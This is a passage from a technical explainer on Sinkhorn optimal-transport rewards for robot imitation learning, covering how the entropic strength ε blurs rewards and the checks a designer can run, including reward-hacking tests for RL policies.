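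Starting from the standing pose, the robot trained with the direct score moved its legs but drifted slightly backwards. The bias correction does not guarantee that an agent can reach the demonstration from far away. The full method did much better, but the size of its lead is uncertain because there was only one training seed. When the robot started from demonstration poses, it walked fastest with the simplest network.

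Oddly, networks trained to approximate the transport score outperformed the score itself, and sampling noise may be part of the reason. On recordings of standing and walking robots, two reference scores using 128 banks each differed by about 0.3 interquartile ranges. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of banks, a 16-bank score would be off by about 0.6, close to the full method's error of 0.667.

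The full method's reward is also least accurate close to the expert's motion, where near-misses matter most. In an offline test, Zou and colleagues measured how well the reward predicted the change in score along a path from the robot's motion to the expert's. The error was 0.28 interquartile ranges a quarter of the way along and 1.05 at the expert's end. Training on the score's true slopes along the path halved the error at the expert's end to 0.52, but it required solving an extra transport problem for each update and took 41 per cent longer.

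### Sharpening the reward after transport

A designer can also leave the plan alone and change how each state's cost becomes a reward. For a state with cost L, *FOCUS* compares the raw reward −L, the exponential exp(−L) and a logarithmic form,

−log(1 − e^(−L) + 10⁻⁷).

When the cost L is small, the logarithmic form is close to −log L, so each halving of the cost adds about 0.7 to the reward. The table gives the final return, averaged over six seeds, as a percentage of the expert's for agents trained with a value function.

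| Ground cost and reward | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid | Muscle-driven humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference, raw | 82 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference, exponential | 99 | 82 | 82 | 91 |
| Squared difference, logarithmic | 99 | 66 | 43 | 46 |
| Cosine, logarithmic | 98 | 90 | 93 | 89 |

With the cosine cost, the exponential form did worse than the logarithmic one on all four tasks, so the better transformation depended on the ground cost. *FOCUS* did not test the raw form with that cost. The logarithmic results with squared differences are also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 15 to 72 on the humanoid.

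The scale of the costs probably explains the cosine result. Each row of a FOCUS plan has a mass of 1/32, so a cosine cost of at most 2 gives a state cost of at most 0.0625. The exponential reward varies only between 0.94 and 1 over that range, so good and bad states get almost the same reward. The logarithmic reward varies between 2.8 and 16.1. A squared-difference cost has no upper limit, so the exponential reward can cover much more of its range.

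Entropic blur limits how much the logarithm can reward precision. If spurious matches give every state a cost of at least 0.018, the logarithmic reward cannot exceed about 4.0. Without that floor, a state with a cost of 0.00001 would earn about 11.5. In the two-point example, a state at 1 earns 16.1 under an exact plan and a near-miss at 0.9 earns 5.3. At ε = 0.25 they earn 4.7 and 4.2, so most of the bonus for precision is lost. The logarithm also cannot correct a wrong ranking of states, because it preserves their order.

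FOCUS adds another source of blur by averaging over expert segments. It compares each window of the agent's motion with eight randomly chosen segments and averages the transport costs, weighting a segment with cost ℓ in proportion to exp(−ℓ/0.5). Suppose a window copies one segment perfectly and the other seven each cost 0.2. The perfect segment gets only 18 per cent of the weight, so the averaged cost is 0.165. Spread over 32 steps, that is about 0.005 per step, which caps the logarithmic reward near 5.3 even if every transport plan is exact.

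A very sharp logarithmic reward can also create exploitable slack. Suppose one trajectory has two states with costs of 0.00001 and 0.04, and another has two states that each cost 0.005. The first trajectory's total cost is four times as high, but its logarithmic rewards total 14.7, compared with 10.6 for the second, because one nearly perfect state outweighs a poor one. Adding a floor of 0.018 to every cost changes the totals to 6.9 and 7.6, which reverses the ranking. The smoothing that hides small errors also stops an agent from offsetting a large error with one precise match.

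## How can a designer tell whether the strength is set well?

A designer can run some checks on the demonstration before training, and others on the plan and the trained agent. A simplified pick-and-place task illustrates them. The arm's position is 0 or 1, and the gripper's opening is 0.2 when open and 0 when closed. The demonstration has four states: the arm waits at 0 with the gripper open, the gripper closes on a block, the arm carries the block to 1, and the gripper opens. The ground cost is squared distance, and the figures for this task are illustrative calculations.

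### Scoring the demonstration against itself

The quickest check is to run Sinkhorn's algorithm with the demonstration on both sides, which gives the self-cost. For this task it is

1/(1 + exp(1/ε)) + 0.04/(1 + exp(0.04/ε)),

where the first term comes from the arm and the second from the gripper. At ε = 0.05, the arm's term is negligible and the gripper's is 0.0124. An agent that held the average pose throughout would pay 0.260, so the self-cost is only 5 per cent of the gap between good and poor behaviour.

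That result is misleading, because holding the average pose is a very large error. A stricter test uses the smallest error that makes the task fail. Suppose the arm moves correctly but the gripper stays half-closed, so it never grips the block. Under an exact plan, this error has a transport cost of 0.010, which is less than the self-cost.

The exact-plan cost is the right comparison because raising ε never lowers a trajectory's transport-only cost. A trajectory can therefore tie with or beat an exact copy at the chosen ε only if its exact cost is at or below the self-cost. At ε = 0.05, the trajectories that meet this condition are those within a root-mean-square distance of 0.11 of the demonstration. That distance is just over half the gripper's range.

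This guarantee applies to total transport-only cost, so it can fail if the designer applies a logarithm or an exponential to each state's cost. It also doesn't cover how diffuse the plan is when the learner is far from the expert.

The designer also has to use the right solver output for the self-cost, which is the transport cost of the regularised plan. *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026) warns that people easily confuse this with the regularised value, which includes the entropy term. For the exact copy at ε = 0.05, the transport cost is 0.0124, but the regularised value is −0.088, or 0.051 if the entropy term is measured relative to the independent plan, as in *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026).

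### Ranking known behaviours before training

The next check scores a few hand-made trajectories whose correct order is obvious.

| Behaviour | Cost at ε = 0.005 | Cost at ε = 0.05 | Cost at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.0000 | 0.0124 | 0.2885 |
| Copy with the arm shifted by 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0149 | 0.2910 |
| Correct arm movement, gripper half-closed | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.2789 |
| Average pose throughout | 0.2600 | 0.2600 | 0.2600 |
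| Stops after closing the gripper | 0.5000 | 0.5124 | 0.5196 |

The reward ranks the behaviors correctly at ε = 0.005. At ε = 0.05, the half-closed gripper scores best although it cannot pick up the block, and at ε = 1, standing still in the average pose scores best. A designer who tested only the average of the whole pose would have approved ε = 0.05, so it helps to average one group of joints at a time, especially joints that move little.

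The truncated trajectory comes last here because it leaves out half of the arm's positions. If the demonstration repeated the same movement ten times, an agent that stopped after one repetition would score the same as a full copy at every ε, because the plan gives every trajectory a total mass of one regardless of length. Lowering ε will not break a tie that remains under an exact plan, because blur did not cause it.

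*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* uses similar comparisons and finds failures even in methods that account for time. TemporalOT can reward a slow agent that never reaches the later subgoals more than one that completes the task. Dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences in order but lets one frame match many, can reward an agent that stalls at an intermediate subgoal as much as one that finishes. The ranking check is therefore useful for these variants too.

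An agent can drift even when the reward ranks behaviours correctly. At ε = 0.026, the exact copy has a cost of 0.0071 and ranks above the half-closed gripper. But an agent that treats the plan as fixed would lose the gripper's movement, because ε is above 0.02, the threshold at which a movement of 0.2 collapses. The designer can check for this by running the frozen-plan procedure on the demonstration. If any joint's range shrinks towards zero, ε is too large for methods that resemble the frozen-plan case.

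### What scaling rules can and cannot do

Most published rules set ε relative to the size of the ground costs. Zou and colleagues set ε to 0.1 times the median cost, with a small minimum to keep it above zero. Shon and colleagues divide the costs by their mean and set ε to 0.05. Klein and colleagues multiply the standard deviation of the costs by a number between 0.001 and 1.

*Sinkhorn Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Entropic Optimal Transport Generalized Bayes* (2026), which concerns statistical inference, instead uses ε = (αh)² with squared distance, where h is the resolution of the data and the user chooses α. In the pick-and-place task, h could be the smallest gap between expert states, 0.2.

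| Rule | ε in the pick-and-place task |
|---|---|
| 0.1 × median cost | 0.052 |
| 0.05 × mean cost | 0.026 |
| 0.001 to 1 × standard deviation of the costs | 0.0005 to 0.5 |
| (αh)², with α = 1 | 0.040 |
| (αh)², with α = 0.5 | 0.010 |

The half-closed gripper outscores the exact copy when ε is above about 0.036, so the median rule fails the ranking check and the mean rule passes it. Neither rule adjusts ε to the precision required of the gripper, because the arm accounts for almost all of the average cost. The resolution rule does, but recording the same movement at twice the frame rate would halve h and divide ε by four, even though the task would require no more precision.

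The median and mean rules also don't guarantee a sharp plan when all the costs are similar. In the earlier example with 256 expert states and one true partner for each learner state, suppose the true partner costs 0.9 and every other match costs 1. The median is 1 and the mean is almost 1, so the median rule sets ε to about 0.1 and the mean rule sets it to about 0.05. The true partner then receives only 1.1 per cent of the learner state's mass under the median rule and 2.8 per cent under the mean rule, and the effective number of matches is about 253 and 222 respectively. The plan's sharpness depends on how large the difference of 0.1 between the costs is relative to ε, but that difference barely affects the median or mean used to set ε.

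Scaling by the standard deviation works much better in this example. Setting ε to a tenth of the standard deviation, about 0.0006, gives the true partner nearly all the mass. However, the standard deviation also includes differences between whole rows or columns, so it can still set ε too high for a robot that stands still. Removing the row and column averages first would make ε much smaller, but the matches would then depend on tiny differences that might only be noise.

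How blurred the plan is also depends on how a method averages its costs. Shon and colleagues describe dividing by each state's own mean cost, but their implementation notes describe a mean over the whole batch. With a batch mean, a state whose candidate actions are close together gets a more blurred plan than one whose actions are far apart. A scaling rule is a reasonable starting point, but the designer still has to measure the plan it produces.

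### Measuring the plan during training

The designer can record the effective number of matches for every learner state at regular intervals during training. Measuring only at the end is not enough, because the plan may have been diffuse while the agent was learning its basic behaviour.

If the number stays close to the size of the demonstration while the reward rises, this suggests that the agent is learning to match an average. The number can also be harmlessly high because the demonstration repeats the same pose. To tell the two cases apart, the designer can compare the spread of each joint's average matches with that joint's spread in the demonstration.

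The effective number only counts a state's partners, so it can look acceptable even when the matching heavily blurs one movement. In the pick-and-place task at ε = 0.05, an exact copy has an effective number of 1.75 out of 4, but the average matches keep all of the arm's range and only 38 per cent of the gripper's.

A low effective number can also hide a timing error. *FOCUS* shows three patterns in its saved plans: diffuse, near-diagonal and shifted. A shifted plan matches the agent's steps to expert steps that are earlier or later in the segment, and these matches can still be sharp. Plotting a few plans alongside the average reveals the shift.

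*FOCUS* also tested its choice of expert segments without training an agent. It compared held-out expert motion with a segment half a stride out of step, then added seven randomly chosen segments. The closest match was in a compatible phase of the stride in 46 to 72 per cent of cases, and the average phase error fell by a factor of three to five. A designer could repeat this test at several values of ε to see whether smoothing makes a match in the wrong phase more likely.

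### Why a good correlation is not enough

The noisy-expert comparison by Chang and colleagues, described earlier, tests the calibration of the OOPS reward. They used Gaussian noise with standard deviations between 0 and 1.5, and each point on their plots averages five trajectories. They report strong correlations between Sinkhorn reward and task reward but give no coefficients in their text.

The test is worth running because a reward that fails it is probably useless. Passing shows that the reward can distinguish an expert from a clumsy version of the same expert. However, much of the correlation could come from the worst trajectories, so the designer should also check it among trajectories whose task return is close to the expert's, to see whether smoothing hides small errors.

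Even a high correlation near the expert may not hold for behaviour that an agent finds by optimising the reward. Learning changes many actions in a coordinated way and favours errors that the reward fails to penalise. For example, an agent trained at ε = 0.05 has an incentive to hold the gripper half-closed for a whole episode. Random noise is very unlikely to produce this behaviour because it pushes the gripper open at one step and closed at the next.

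*Correlated Proxies* describes the same problem in a traffic simulator. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a good proxy for traffic flow. When a policy maximised the speed-based reward, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of the original driving policy. The correlation gives little information about states and actions that the original policy rarely or never visits, where the two rewards can differ by any amount.

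Many different rewards can therefore pass the same calibration test. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, rather than a single reward. A designer with a Sinkhorn reward can more simply add the agent's checkpoints to the calibration plot. If the checkpoints earn more Sinkhorn reward than noisy experts with the same task return, the agent may be exploiting slack.

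### Rescoring the trained agent

After training, the designer can rescore saved trajectories with ε ten times smaller and with the Sinkhorn divergence, then check whether their ranking changes. The comparison should include new expert episodes and agents trained by other methods. The solver must run until the plan's totals are correct. *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* stops the solver when no total is off by more than 10⁻⁹ or when the cost stops changing. The second condition is risky here because an unfinished run can stay at the same wrong cost for many passes.

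If rescoring at a smaller ε changes the ranking a lot, that suggests the original ε was blurring the reward. In the pick-and-place task, the half-closed gripper scores better than the exact copy at ε = 0.05 but worse at 0.005. The Sinkhorn divergence at ε = 0.05 also ranks them correctly, giving the exact copy 0 and the half-closed gripper 0.0019. That gap is only a fifth of the gap under an exact plan, so ordinary variation between episodes could hide it. Rescoring at a smaller ε is the clearer test when the designer has enough compute for the extra passes.

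If the ranking stays the same, the likely cause is the ground cost or one of the other faults described earlier, such as ignored time order. Blur may still have slowed the agent's learning without making the reward favour the wrong behaviour.

Chang and colleagues scored the final OOPS trajectories with different solvers and values of ε, which is close to this check. But they scored only one method's agents, so the comparison could not show a change in ranking.

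### Measuring the task directly

All of these distance scores depend on the ground cost, so they can agree with one another and still miss a failure. On Walker2d, for example, Chang and colleagues found that the PWIL agent was closer to the expert in state–action distance, but the OOPS agent earned 95 per cent of the expert's return, compared with 87 per cent for PWIL.

Zou and colleagues give an even clearer example. When their robot started from the standing pose, the full method and the version without flow matching had the same Sinkhorn distance from the demonstration, 0.285. Yet the robot trained with the full method walked faster and fell about half as often.

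For walking, useful measures are forward speed, falls and each joint's range of motion. Zou and colleagues calculate that range as the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the joint's position within each second, which reduces the effect of brief spikes. This measure detected the standing robots, and it would also detect a half-closed gripper, but not one that opens and closes at the wrong time.

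How a measure is defined can change the comparison. Zou and colleagues calculate speed between the fifth and tenth seconds and leave out episodes that end before then, so a method could look faster because its worst episodes are missing. On that measure, the full method was 2.3 times as fast as the version without flow matching, but over all 1,024 episodes it travelled only 23 per cent further, 2.97 metres against 2.42. For the pick-and-place task, the corresponding measures would be whether the block left the table and how far from its target it came to rest.
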